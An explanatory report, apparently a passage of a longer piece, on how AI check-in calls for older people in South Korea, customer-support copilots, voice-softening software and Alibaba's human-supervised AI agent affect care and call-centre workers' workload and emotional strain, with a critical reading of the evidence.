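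Staff seem to prefer this division. Trainum's review found them more receptive to robots for physically demanding or indirect tasks than for feeding, bathing, companionship or emotional support. A technology developer told Asia Times that efficiency is often welcome, "but not at the cost of losing the human touch". AI companions for older people living at home have a different role, because often no care worker is there to take over.

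Lee and colleagues found that as robots did more of the tasks they were designed for, care workers put more effort into "human touch" tasks. This could make the job more rewarding, especially for people who became carers because they like older people but spent much of their time lifting them. It could also make the job more emotionally tiring, and burnout in the Flemish homes was higher where the emotional burden was greater.

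The robot studies can't show which effect is stronger, because none reports scores from a burnout or compassion fatigue questionnaire. They also don't test whether workers who rely on sensors become worse at noticing when a resident is restless or in pain.

### Sensors and lower staffing ratios

Japan has since relaxed staffing ratios for some homes that use sensors. When these homes need fewer night rounds, they can now put fewer people on the shift instead of letting staff rest or spend longer with residents.

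The studies discussed here don't measure how the relaxed rules have affected workload. The 2017 data are too old to show this directly, but they do show how staffing compared with the standard minimum. An average long-term care home had 62 residents, which required 21 care workers and nurses, and it reported 49. On those figures, lowering the minimum by a tenth would make no difference to most homes.

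But the figures overstate how much room homes have to cut staff. They count each part-timer as a full worker, and may include staff who work in day care or home visiting run by the same establishment. A home with enough staff on average may also be short of them at night, when sensors are most useful and managers are most tempted to cut a post.

Suppose three people work an eight-hour night shift and are busy throughout, which makes 24 hours of work. Sensors then remove three hours of routine checks. If all three people stay, each gains an hour. If the home takes one of them off the shift, the other two have 21 hours of work to do and only 16 hours between them. The sensors would have to save eight hours, a third of the work, before two people could manage without being busier. Even then, when a resident who has fallen needs both of them, nobody is free to answer the next alert.

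## Automated calls and companions for older people at home

Unlike a nursing home resident, an older person who falls ill alone at home may have nobody nearby to notice. In 2024, South Korea had 3,920 "lonely deaths", in which an isolated person died alone (Devadasan, 2026, *AI companion dolls offer comfort to South Korea's ageing population*). Local governments there phone and visit people who live alone, and many now have an AI make some of the calls. The most widely used system, CareCall, from the internet company Naver, started in one district of Busan in November 2021. By August 2024, more than half of the country's cities, counties and districts had adopted it (Asia Business Daily, *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half*).

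### From the phone call to the follow-up

*Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) and *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describe how a call can lead to help.

1. A public worker registers the person on a website.
2. The AI phones once or twice a week and asks about meals, sleep, health, exercise and going out. A language model writes its replies, so the person can also talk about something else. Calls last about 90 seconds on average. Since 2022 the AI has been able to refer to earlier calls.
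3. Software marks each of the five topics as positive, negative or unknown, and looks for signs of an emergency, such as chest pain or difficulty breathing.
4. The results and the recording appear on a dashboard. If nobody answers, the system retries up to three times and then reports a missed call.
5. A worker checks the recordings for problems, phones the person if something seems wrong, and passes serious cases to welfare or health services.

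The Star's *They said AI saved me* (2026) reports that Chung Yun-hee was vomiting and in severe pain when the AI rang. She managed a few words and hung up. The system alerted a social worker, who arranged help, and Chung had emergency surgery for a hernia, according to ICT&Health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026).

Chung was lucky the phone rang when it did, because two 90-second calls cover only three minutes of a week. Naver's developers told Jo's team in 2022 that they didn't trust CareCall's detection enough to connect it to the emergency services. They had decided that the product was not meant for sending emergency help.

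### What the monitoring staff gained and took on

Jo and colleagues studied a trial of CareCall with 301 people in Seoul in the summer of 2022. They observed focus groups with 14 users and interviewed five users, ten developers and five "teleoperators", part-time workers the city had hired to monitor the calls. The users were in their 50s and 60s and mostly men, so older people's experience may differ. Jo was an intern at Naver, and two of the three co-authors worked there.

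The teleoperators said the AI saved them a great deal of work. Each followed 20 to 28 people. One said that phoning 26 people twice a week to repeat the same questions would be "both mentally and physically exhausting". She also expected conversations to wander and last half an hour, which would add up to 26 hours of calls in a 16-hour working week. Some of her relief therefore came from not having to hold long, wandering conversations, which may be exactly what a lonely person wants.

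Listening to the recordings also helped the teleoperators decide whom to worry about. They could spend less time on people with jobs and friends, and more on those who lay in bed all day.

The calls also created new work, because people asked the AI for things it couldn't provide, such as lunch deliveries, a repaired refrigerator, someone to go with them to the doctor, or money for treatment. Seoul's teleoperators had no authority over these services and could only pass the requests on. One said, "I felt really bad, but I couldn't help." In some other places, welfare officers monitored the calls themselves and could sign people up for free lunches. Workers probably find it less distressing, and more rewarding, to hear about a need when they can do something about it.

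The AI sometimes made the calls uncomfortable to listen to. It kept asking people with severe back pain whether they had been for a walk, because it couldn't yet remember what they had told it. In *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (2024), Jo, Jeong and colleagues later compared 66 users of a version with memory and 81 users of the version without it. Those whose calls had memory gave more detail about their health, although some tired of repeated questions about a chronic illness. The extra detail gives staff better information, and probably more to follow up.

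None of the teleoperators filled in a burnout questionnaire, and they had been doing the job for only two months.

### How much work the calls save

Naver promotes CareCall as a way to reduce social workers' workload, for example in Futurium's *AI for people*. In March 2026 Naver published *네이버 케어콜 사회적가치 측정* ("Measuring the social value of Naver CareCall"), an evaluation by researchers at Yonsei University. The researchers asked the agencies that use CareCall what had changed and assigned a monetary value to each change.

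| Estimated benefit | Million won |
|---|---|
| Staff time saved on phone calls | 15.5 |
| Staff time saved on visits | 13.4 |
| Staff time saved on complaints | 27.8 |
| Staff time saved on delivering public notices | 133.6 |
| Less counselling for staff, because of reduced emotional labour | 3.8 |
| Suicides prevented | 7,031 |
| Lonely deaths prevented | 3,984 |
| All benefits, including others not listed | 14,376 |

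The savings for staff are tiny. At the study's rate of 17,842 won an hour, the time saved on phone calls comes to about 870 hours across all the responding agencies. Some agencies had negative savings on some items, meaning that the work had increased. Savings in staff time and running costs together make up 1.4% of the total, and two-thirds of them come from automated public notices rather than check-up calls. The only figure that concerns emotional strain, the saving on counselling, is less than $3,000.

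About three-quarters of the total comes from deaths that CareCall supposedly prevented. Whenever an agency reported that a call had revealed a risk of suicide or lonely death, the researchers counted the person's lost future earnings in full, as if everyone at risk would otherwise have died. They valued preventing a middle-aged person's suicide at 444 million won and a very old person's at 5.6 million. Sixteen middle-aged people at risk would account for the whole figure for suicide.

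The evaluation also compared areas that had adopted CareCall with similar areas that hadn't. Emergency-room visits by people over 60 fell by 9.2% relative to the other areas, and lonely deaths by 44.2%. The lonely-death comparison covers just two provinces or large cities on each side. The emergency-room comparison covers 43 districts on each side, but its data end in 2023, and only about 6,000 people in the whole country were receiving the calls in October 2022. That is far too few people to have cut emergency visits by nearly a tenth, so something else about those districts must explain most of the difference.

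A trial of a similar system, from the telecoms company SKT, should give better evidence about staff. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (2025), describes how researchers at Seoul National University randomly assigned older people to receive two AI calls a week for 12 weeks or only their usual care. The trial enrolled 400 people and measures care workers' burnout with the Maslach inventory. However, the researchers randomised the older people rather than the workers. Workers with clients in both groups can't be classed as either having the AI or not, which will make any change in burnout hard to interpret. The researchers plan to publish by March 2027.

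### Loneliness, depression and unanswered calls

Kang and colleagues followed 80 people with dementia in Seoul, most of them living alone, who received 63 CareCall calls over 31 weeks. Their median score on a 15-point depression scale fell from 8.5 to 6.0, and their memory scores rose slightly. However, the study had no control group, and some of its authors work for Naver. The participants were also clients of a dementia centre, whose nurses visited them at home to do the tests, so human attention may have helped as much as the calls did.

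Controlled trials are less encouraging. ICT&Health reports that a 2026 review in *BMC Geriatrics* found no significant reduction in loneliness when it pooled the three randomised trials of conversational AI for older people that had measured it. Those trials had only 190 participants in total, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

The calls can't help people who don't answer. Choi, Khor and colleagues, in *Who is left behind?*, studied 2,990 people in Jeongeup, a rural area, who had agreed to receive CareCall and got 12 or 13 calls each. About 11% never answered. These people were more likely to have low incomes or difficulty with everyday activities, both reasons to check on them, but people who lived alone or had more symptoms of depression tended to answer more often. Khor and Choi, in *Typologies of older adult engagement with AI check-in calls*, found that 24% of a similar group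 answered reliably but said little, and a short answer such as "I'm fine" shows that someone is alive but not much about how they are.

Unanswered calls are probably the most common kind of false alarm. The 11% in Jeongeup amounts to about 335 people. If staff had followed up every missed call, they would have had to make about 335 checks a week for this group alone, and few of those people are likely to have been in danger. A service that stopped checking after several missed calls would save that work but could overlook someone who had collapsed. None of the CareCall studies reports how often alerts were false.

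Even a completely accurate calling system creates work when it finds people who need help, as a chatbot does when it refers people to a crisis line. Madrid's city council uses an AI called PALOMA to phone people over 75 who live alone. In just over 2,000 completed conversations, 646 people asked the city to follow up, according to ICT&Health. Some of them might never have asked without the call.

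### Hyodol, a doll that talks

Hyodol is a soft doll, about 15 inches tall, that looks and acts like a small child. It talks, sings, and reminds its owner to eat, exercise and take medicine. Unlike CareCall, it provides company all day. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old who lives alone near Seoul, said she prefers her doll to people, according to Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026).

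Users have reported feeling less lonely and less depressed after living with the doll, but this evidence, like Kang's study, lacks a control group. Some people also don't want to keep the doll. *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* compares low-income immigrants in the United States who kept their Hyodol with others who returned it. A survey of current owners would miss those who returned it, just as surveys of nursing homes can miss the robots that homes sent back.

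Figures on Hyodol's false alarms are hard to find. A doll that someone talks to all day picks up far more speech than two short calls do, including passing complaints and jokes about dying. If welfare staff had to review all of it, such a doll could easily make more work for them than CareCall does.

### Relatives and paid carers

AI calls could also help relatives, who might worry less if something checked on their mother every few days. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* tested this in South Korea with an AI speaker and automated check-in calls, but without a control group. Carers' average score on the Zarit Burden Interview, a standard questionnaire scored out of 88, fell from 17.1 to 16.2, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The older people were only mildly frail, and their carers had little burden to relieve. In other research,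 carers of people with dementia averaged about 51 on the same questionnaire.

The carers did feel less strongly that they were the older person's only support. This benefit is plausible because the person now had another source of help. But the questionnaire has 22 items, and at the usual 5% level, on average about one would show a "significant" change by chance.

Another Korean app answers the repeated phone calls that some people with dementia make to their families. It speaks in a relative's voice, then gives the family a summary of the conversation, according to Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea*. A daughter who gets the same anxious call ten times in a working day may badly need this. It could also lead her to answer fewer calls herself and miss one in which her father had something new to tell her.

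*We Are the Dirty Hands (2026)* examines what home care aides think of AI that monitors older people at home. Many aides work part-time for low wages. They worried that clients would need them for fewer hours. They also worried that people who disliked the technology would hire carers informally, leaving the carers without an agency to turn to if a client abused them. The paper distinguishes "reducing caregiver burden and reducing caregiver work". If nobody has to sit with an older person all afternoon, a relative gains free time but an aide may lose pay.

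### Does machine company replace human company?

*In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow, raises two main objections to giving older people robots for company. The first is that robots would replace human contact. Because care providers are short of money, the Sparrows expected them to use robots to employ fewer people rather than to give staff more time to talk. Even a cleaning robot could deprive someone of their chat with the cleaner. The second objection is that the comfort depends on deception. A machine doesn't care about anyone, so a person who feels loved by one is mistaken about something important, even if the feeling is pleasant.

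CareCall largely avoids the second objection because it presents itself as an AI, and its developers tried to stop it from suggesting things it can't do, such as a trip to a karaoke bar. Hyodol is more open to the objection because it imitates a child. Older people interviewed for Inquirer's *Can AI robots replace family?* called their companion robots "human" or "family". They may not have been deceived, since people also call a dog family without thinking it is a person. The objection is much stronger for someone with dementia who hears a daughter's voice on the phone. The app tells callers that they are talking to an AI, but a person with dementia may forget this.

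Defenders of AI companionship answer the first objection by saying that many older people would otherwise have nobody. South Korea's public housing corporation is extending AI calls to tenants nationwide because it lacks the money and staff to meet demand, according to Asia Business Daily's *LH to Expand Nationwide AI Care Call Service for Elderly Residents*. But that isn't true of all users, since most people in the Seoul trial already received regular calls from public officials. One user, afraid of dying alone, had signed up for calls from a welfare centre, a health centre and a church.

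Some of the Seoul users still preferred the AI. One found the officials' calls perfunctory. Another felt sorry for an official who had to phone at the weekend, and was glad not to feel that way about a machine. The human contact that an AI might replace is sometimes a hurried call from an overworked stranger, and losing that matters less than the Sparrows' argument suggests.

The best test of the first objection is whether people got fewer visits and calls from other people after AI was introduced. In Seoul, the AI calls were added to the human ones, so contact increased, though partly because the trial was short. In Naver's survey of agencies, time spent on visits fell, by about 750 hours if the researchers used the same hourly rate as for phone calls. The agencies that responded accounted for about 42% of all CareCall calls. If they also had 42% of its roughly 30,000 users, those users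 lost an average of three and a half minutes of visits each. That is too little to be mass replacement, although some people could still have lost their visits altogether.

Visits from family matter more to most people, and nobody appears to have measured whether they have become less frequent. Choi and colleagues found no link between how often people answered the AI and how often they saw or spoke to family and friends, but this doesn't show whether a son phoned less once he knew that CareCall was checking on his mother. The SKT trial won't show this either, because both groups keep their usual home visits and the researchers aren't counting contact with relatives. They could have found out by asking participants, before and after the 12 weeks, who had visited or phoned them in the past seven days.

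## An AI assistant for customer-support agents

Customer support is emotional labour. Agents have to stay polite to customers who swear at them or type in capitals, and by industry estimates 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year. Support companies record every chat, how long it took and when each agent left the job, so researchers can follow thousands of workers without surveying them. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) used such records to study an AI assistant at a large company that sells business software. Their data cover 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom got the assistant.

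### How the copilot learned from the best agents

Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from owners of small American businesses. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong.

The copilot ran on GPT-3. Its developer trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes and gave extra weight to those of top performers. The best agents tend to ask more questions before offering a solution and know how to calm an angry customer, but such habits are hard to write down as rules. Further training favoured replies that expressed empathy. Like the Dutch helpline's tool, the copilot drew on conversations that had gone well, but it wrote a reply for the current customer instead of displaying an old one. Agents could ignore its suggestions, and on average followed 38% of them.

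The company introduced the copilot mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Each agent first had to take a three-hour class, and only two people taught it, so colleagues on the same team got access at different times. In the average team, 5% of agents had the copilot in October and 70% in January. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this staggered start to estimate its effect with the equation

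yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + β·AIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of problems that agent *i* solved per hour in month *t*. The term δₜ captures anything that affected everyone that month, such as tax season, αᵢ captures how good the agent generally is, and Xᵢₜ is the agent's time in the job. The variable AIᵢₜ is 1 once the agent has the copilot and 0 before. The coefficient β is the effect of the copilot, and εᵢₜ is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

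Agents with the copilot solved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it, a difference of 0.8. But the agents who got it were already better, and everyone improves with practice. Adjusting for both reduces the effect to 0.30 problems an hour.

| Outcome | Before the copilot | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
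| Average length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Share of problems solved | 82% | +1.3 points (could be chance) |

Newcomers and weaker agents gained most. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no reliable change. Agents with less than a month in the job solved 0.7 more problems per hour, and those with more than a year gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience who used the copilot did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

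The best agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied, yet these agents followed more of the copilot's suggestions over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that they may have accepted adequate suggestions rather than make the effort to write something better. That may be a relief for a tired agent, but it is also consistent with automation bias. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

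Managers decided which agents took the class first, which could have biased the results. The researchers found a larger gain when they used the date an agent's team first got the copilot instead of the date the agent got it.

### Politer customers and fewer resignations

Three of the results relate to emotional strain. The researchers had a language model score the tone of customers' messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the average rose by 0.18, a large change equal to half a standard deviation. Customers asked for a manager in roughly 4.5% of chats instead of 6%. Among agents in their first six months, the proportion who left fell by about 10 percentage points from 25%.

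It isn't obvious why customers became politer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the copilot's designers trained it to be empathic, but the tone of agents' messages barely changed because it was already very positive. Customers may have been responding to quicker answers and clearer English, which the study also found.

Agents also dealt with more customers, which offsets some of the benefit. An agent handling 2.4 chats an hour without the copilot would hear about 1.15 requests for a manager in an eight-hour shift. With the copilot, the same agent would handle 2.77 chats an hour and hear about 1.0 requests per shift. These unpleasant requests therefore fall by about 13% per shift, roughly half as much as they fall per chat.

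The fall in resignations is the least certain result. An agent leaves only once, so the researchers couldn't compare the same agent before and after getting the copilot, and managers may have given it to people they expected to stay. Higher pay, rather than less distressing work, could also explain some of the fall. Bonuses made up an estimated 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, and managers thought the copilot had increased those bonuses.

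The researchers did not measure the agents' stress, burnout or job satisfaction, and they had no data on pay. They warn that the company might raise its targets once enough agents were meeting them, and calculate that it could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours. Either higher targets or reduced hours could take away any relief the agents had gained.

The company assigned each chat to whichever agent was free, without screening, so the copilot did not change the mix of cases agents handled. For that reason, the finding that customers were politer also doesn't show what happens when a bot answers first.

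### What happened when the copilot failed

Software outages let the researchers test whether agents were learning from the copilot or only relying on it. The copilot occasionally stopped making suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it by running a load test. If agents had learned nothing, their chats during an outage should have taken as long as they did before the copilot was introduced, or longer if their skills had faded.

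Chats during copilot outages took about 15% to 25% less time than the same agents' chats had taken before they got the copilot. Agents were hardly any faster during an outage after one month with the copilot, but they were faster after three. Those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start improved, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. We would expect this pattern if agents were learning from the copilot, and it is the best evidence so far that a copilot can teach its users.

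These results call for caution because outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. When the copilot was working, chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before, and it would be odd if agents were really faster without its help. Customers who wrote in during an outage may have had simpler problems. The researchers also had no record of whether each chat solved the problem, so the test doesn't show whether the agents' quick answers were right.

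The outage test measured only the length of chats, not whether agents stayed as good with upset customers when the copilot was off, which matters more for crisis lines. The researchers had already scored the tone of each chat, so they could have compared customers' tone during outages and at other times. Much of what these agents learned was probably how to diagnose faults in a fairly stable product, which is closer to memorising a manual than to comforting someone. The test also covered only hours without the copilot, whereas a counsellor who moved from chat to telephone calls would lose it permanently.

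### Thirteen agents at a Chinese power company

For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) spent a week at a call centre of the Guangxi Power Grid company in southern China and interviewed 13 of its staff about what the work was like. The agents used the AI mostly to take notes. It transcribed calls as they happened, filled in forms and labelled customers' emotions.

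The agents liked not having to type and memorise so much. Customers often say an address or an ID number too quickly to catch, and the agent can scroll back through the transcript to find it. One agent said, "I really can't do without it." When his headset failed and he could no longer hear the customer, he continued the call by reading the transcript.

But the AI also made work, which Qin and colleagues divide into three kinds of burden.

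- Learning: agents had to find out where the AI failed and work around it. It gave phone numbers in fragments, confused words that sound alike and often couldn't follow Cantonese or a strong accent.
- Compliance: the company requires standard terms in its records, but the AI wrote long descriptions in everyday language. One team leader said that by the time she had trimmed a draft, she might have finished sooner by typing it herself.
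- Psychological: surplus text, such as several versions of a reply, got in the way, and agents found this frustrating when they were busy or under stress.

The AI was least useful in emotional calls. According to one agent, a call with an upset customer might last more than half an hour, but the transcript could stop after the first 10 or 15 minutes. The AI seemed to base its emotion labels on volume, so it marked customers who simply spoke loudly as having a bad attitude. Most agents ignored the labels because they could hear when someone was angry.

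Qin and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the psychological burden rose or fell overall. A study of thirteen people at one centre couldn't settle that, and at least three of the authors work for the company, which may have made the agents more careful about what they said. The interviews are more useful as a warning about time records. If an agent saves a few minutes on typing but spends them correcting a form, the company's data would show no slowdown, but the agent might well go home more irritated.

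### Do people get the angriest calls?

Many companies now have a bot answer first, and call-centre workers and their unions say this leaves them with the hardest and angriest customers. Isaacs (2026), in *Angry callers, complex calls*, interviewed Sean O'Brady, who studies call centres at McMaster University in Canada. He said that AI does "the simple stuff" and that complicated calls now make up most of the workers' volume. He also said that many workers are on medication and more are taking stress leave. He gave no figures. He described managers using AI transcripts to find every mistake an agent makes, which would add to the strain even if the calls were easy.

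The most direct numbers come from a South Korean survey of 168 call-centre workers by the research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions, reported in *S. Korea* (Lee, 2026). Average daily complaints rose 18%, from 8.55 before AI to 10.08 afterwards. Of the respondents, 60.8% said their working conditions had got worse, and 63.1% had dealt with complaints caused by the AI. One worker described spending an extra hour after each shift on paperwork from calls.

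The survey included centres with no AI, so only some respondents had experienced it. The percentages for that group all fit a total of 130 people, which would mean 79 thought conditions had worsened. The 23.7% who "had expected" AI to improve conditions fit 9 of the remaining 38 respondents, so they probably worked for employers that hadn't introduced it yet. The union surveyed people only once, so the "before" figure presumably relies on memory. Workers with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond. For comparison, *Making call center jobs better*, an older American survey of call-centre stress, had 2,100 respondents, all of them union members.

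A survey by Calabrio, which sells software to contact centres, had more positive results. Lagonsin (2026), in *Contact centres report rising morale but AI doubts grow*, reports that more than 500 contact-centre staff in Europe and North America described better morale and more support from managers, although their conversations were becoming more complex. Calabrio has as much interest in positive results as a union has in negative ones. The two surveys also covered different countries and used different questions, so both could be accurate.

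Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 heads of customer service and found that 85% were expanding their agents' responsibilities as AI reduced the number of contacts, while 31% had made or planned layoffs because of AI. In Australia, the Finance Sector Union interviewed bank, insurance and pension-fund workers for a report published in November. The workers said that AI had given customers false information and that frontline staff took most of the resulting frustration, according to *Finance workers* (The Guardian (CPA), 2026). This article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper reprints the union's account and doesn't give the number of workers interviewed.

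A bot that handles simple questions almost certainly leaves human agents with a larger share of complicated ones, as in the example of the 40-contact shift. The evidence that the remaining customers are angrier is weaker, and much of it concerns anger at the bot. In a separate Korean survey of 706 people who had used AI at call centres, 54.2% were dissatisfied and only 18% satisfied. Better bots, or a quick way past them to a person, should reduce that anger. But better bots will also take over more of the moderately easy calls, so the calls left for agents will be even harder on average.

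None of these surveys followed the same workers before and after their employer introduced a bot, or used a burnout questionnaire. A company could do most of this with data it already has, by scoring the tone of each agent's calls in the months before and after, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with chats, and counting how many angry calls each agent took per shift.

### Software that softens angry voices

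The Japanese telecoms company SoftBank sells a product that changes how an angry customer sounds. The idea came from a staff competition for new businesses, and SoftBank (2024) called the early version "Emotion Canceling". The company launched it as SoftVoice in February 2026. That October, a rule took effect requiring Japanese employers to protect their staff from abusive customers.

SoftVoice analyses features of the customer's voice, such as pitch and intensity, during the call and makes aggressive speech sound calmer to the agent without changing the words. It can also play up to three stages of automated warning to a customer who is abusive or won't end the call, so the agent doesn't have to. The warnings may be the more valuable function, because telling a furious person to stop shouting is hard emotional labour.

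SoftBank (2026) reports that in development tests, SoftVoice cut an index of perceived anger by more than 30% compared with the unaltered audio, with no measurable harm to call quality or handling time. The company says these results suggest that SoftVoice can reduce stress, but it reports no measurements of agents' stress, sick leave or resignations. Agents also still hear any insults, though in a milder voice. A convincing test of whether SoftVoice reduces stress would be to switch it on for randomly chosen shifts and ask agents at the end of every shift how exhausted they were.

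Tone also carries information. An agent who can't hear that a customer is losing patience may apologise too late or sound too cheerful, and make the customer angrier. That risk may be worth taking at a complaint desk, but losing that information would be dangerous on a crisis line, where a counsellor listens to the caller's voice to judge how much danger the caller is in.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

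Two companies that cut human support in favour of AI have publicly backed down, though neither gave up on AI. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, introduced an AI agent in 2024, laid off workers and paused hiring. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and ended up with "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He promised customers would always be able to reach a human.

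Klarna began to test what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber-type" arrangement, in which people log in from home when they want to work, rather than giving people their old jobs back. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, he hoped it would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna employs through outsourcing firms. Customer Experience Dive reports that Klarna recruits some of these workers from its own customers, and that the AI answers the easy questions while human help becomes a "VIP experience". Someone who takes only the difficult conversations, alone at home, could easily have a harder time than an agent in an office with colleagues to complain to. Klarna has published nothing on how these workers are coping.

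By November 2025, Klarna said its AI was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million. It also claimed that customers were as satisfied with the AI as with people. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had lost staff who knew the business well. Klarna spent $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, up from $51 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). Revenue grew faster, so this spending fell from about 6.2% of revenue to 5.6%, but spending per customer rose slightly.

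Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a much smaller cut. In July 2025 it announced that it would make 45 customer service staff redundant, saying a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union called this an "outright lie". It said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phone, according to National Technology's *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

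In August the bank admitted to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that it had made an "error". It told HRD that it had overlooked some relevant business factors in its assessment (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). The 45 workers could keep their jobs, move to another role or leave. If the union was right about the calls, the cut would have given the remaining staff more work as well as harder work. The plan caused strain even though the bank dropped it. The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, told The Nightly that the workers had spent weeks not knowing whether they could pay their bills (*Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*).

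The bank has since cut far more jobs elsewhere. By September 2026 the union had counted more than 1,000 job cuts that year, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). Most of the cuts described in the article were in technology, and the bank said more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles at the bank. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reported that in November a parliamentary committee summoned the heads of Australia's four largest banks to hearings, where it was expected to question them about AI and moving work overseas.

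## Alibaba's experiment with staff supervising an AI agent

Whereas Klarna and Commonwealth Bank tried to manage with fewer people, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba let an AI conduct some customer chats while a worker watched, ready to take over. It tested this in August 2024 on Taobao, its main shopping site, in a randomised experiment with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. One of the five authors works for Alibaba.

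### How the workers supervised the AI

Taobao's support staff are gig workers who answer customers remotely by text, usually with about three chats open at once. For common problems, they follow decision trees of standard replies and remedies. In an earlier Alibaba experiment, an AI only suggested messages to workers. The new system could question the customer, check the order and apply the standard remedy by itself.

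Software sorted the incoming chats. Only standard problems were eligible for the AI, and these made up 5.8% of the sample. More than half of them concerned payments. Workers handled all other chats alone, as before.

Each AI chat had a designated worker, who could watch it on a separate screen while serving other customers. A technical alarm alerted the worker when the customer wanted something the AI couldn't do, and an emotional alarm did so when the customer's wording suggested frustration or doubts about the service. Workers could also step in before either alarm. After taking over, the worker finished the chat.

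Alibaba paid workers by the number of chats, multiplied by a bonus for quality. For chats eligible for the AI, it paid by number alone, whether the AI or a person resolved them, so a bad rating apparently did not lower the worker's pay.

For the first 14 days of August, people handled every chat. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the AI, while the other 345 carried on as usual. The supervisors oversaw 11,507 AI chats, or about 38 each. On average, each supervisor took over roughly 25 chats, and the AI finished the other 13 alone.

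### Faster chats and lower ratings

Wang and colleagues compared changes in the supervisors' results with changes in the other workers' results over the same days. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within seven days.

| Chats | Duration | Rating (1 to 5) | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for the AI | −16.8% | −0.412 | +2.3 points (could be chance) |
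| Handled by people alone | −1.8% | +0.091 | +0.2 points (could be chance) |
| All | −3.2% | +0.055 (could be chance) | +0.3 points (could be chance) |

The AI saved time, but customers gave lower ratings to the chats it conducted. A small rise in ratings for the other chats made up for this because there were far more of them. The AI may also have left slightly more problems unsolved, since repeat contacts rose by a statistically significant 2.5 points in an hour-by-hour version of the analysis.

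That gain is hard to explain. The researchers attribute it to freed attention, since supervisors switched away from their own chats less often. But supervisors spent only six fewer seconds away from each chat, out of more than 200 seconds, and the AI relieved each of them of only 13 complete chats from a 17-day workload of over 500. The pay rules may have contributed. Supervisors still earned a quality bonus on their own chats and, unlike workers without the AI, could neglect an AI chat for a while without leaving the customer unanswered.

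### Where the lost ratings came from

To see when handovers worked, the researchers paired each AI chat with a similar one that a person had handled from the start. They matched chats on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past record, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message was. They reported log changes as if they were percentages, so the table also gives the converted figures.

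| What happened | Share of AI chats | Duration, as reported | Duration, converted | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alarm | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (could be chance) | −0.007 (could be chance) |
| Emotional alarm | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (could be chance) | −0.524 |
| No handover | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.6 points (could be chance) | −0.858 |

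Technical handovers took longer than chats handled entirely by people, but customers rated them just as highly. Emotional handovers did badly on every measure. Chats the AI handled alone were much faster, but their ratings fell almost as far as those of emotional handovers.

Multiplying each change in rating by its share of the chats, with the technical effect taken as zero, shows how much each group contributed to the overall fall:

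(0.441 × 0) + (0.086 × −0.928) + (0.123 × −0.524) + (0.350 × −0.858) ≈ −0.44

This is close to the −0.412 in the first table, although that estimate compares randomised groups of workers over time and this one compares matched chats. The agreement may be partly luck, because the same calculation for duration gives a reduction of only about 9%, compared with 15% from the first method after conversion.

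About two-thirds of the fall in ratings (0.30 of the 0.44) comes from chats that no person entered, with customers who set off no alarm and whom no worker noticed. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, describes the failure to rescue angry customers as the paper's key finding. It may well be the most important finding for the workers, but if every emotional handover had gone as well as a chat with a person, the fall in ratings would have been less than a fifth smaller.

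The AI seems to have solved these customers' problems about as often as a person would have, since they came back no more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that the customers disliked the way the AI communicated. Some may also have given up, which would count as a success on this measure because they didn't return.

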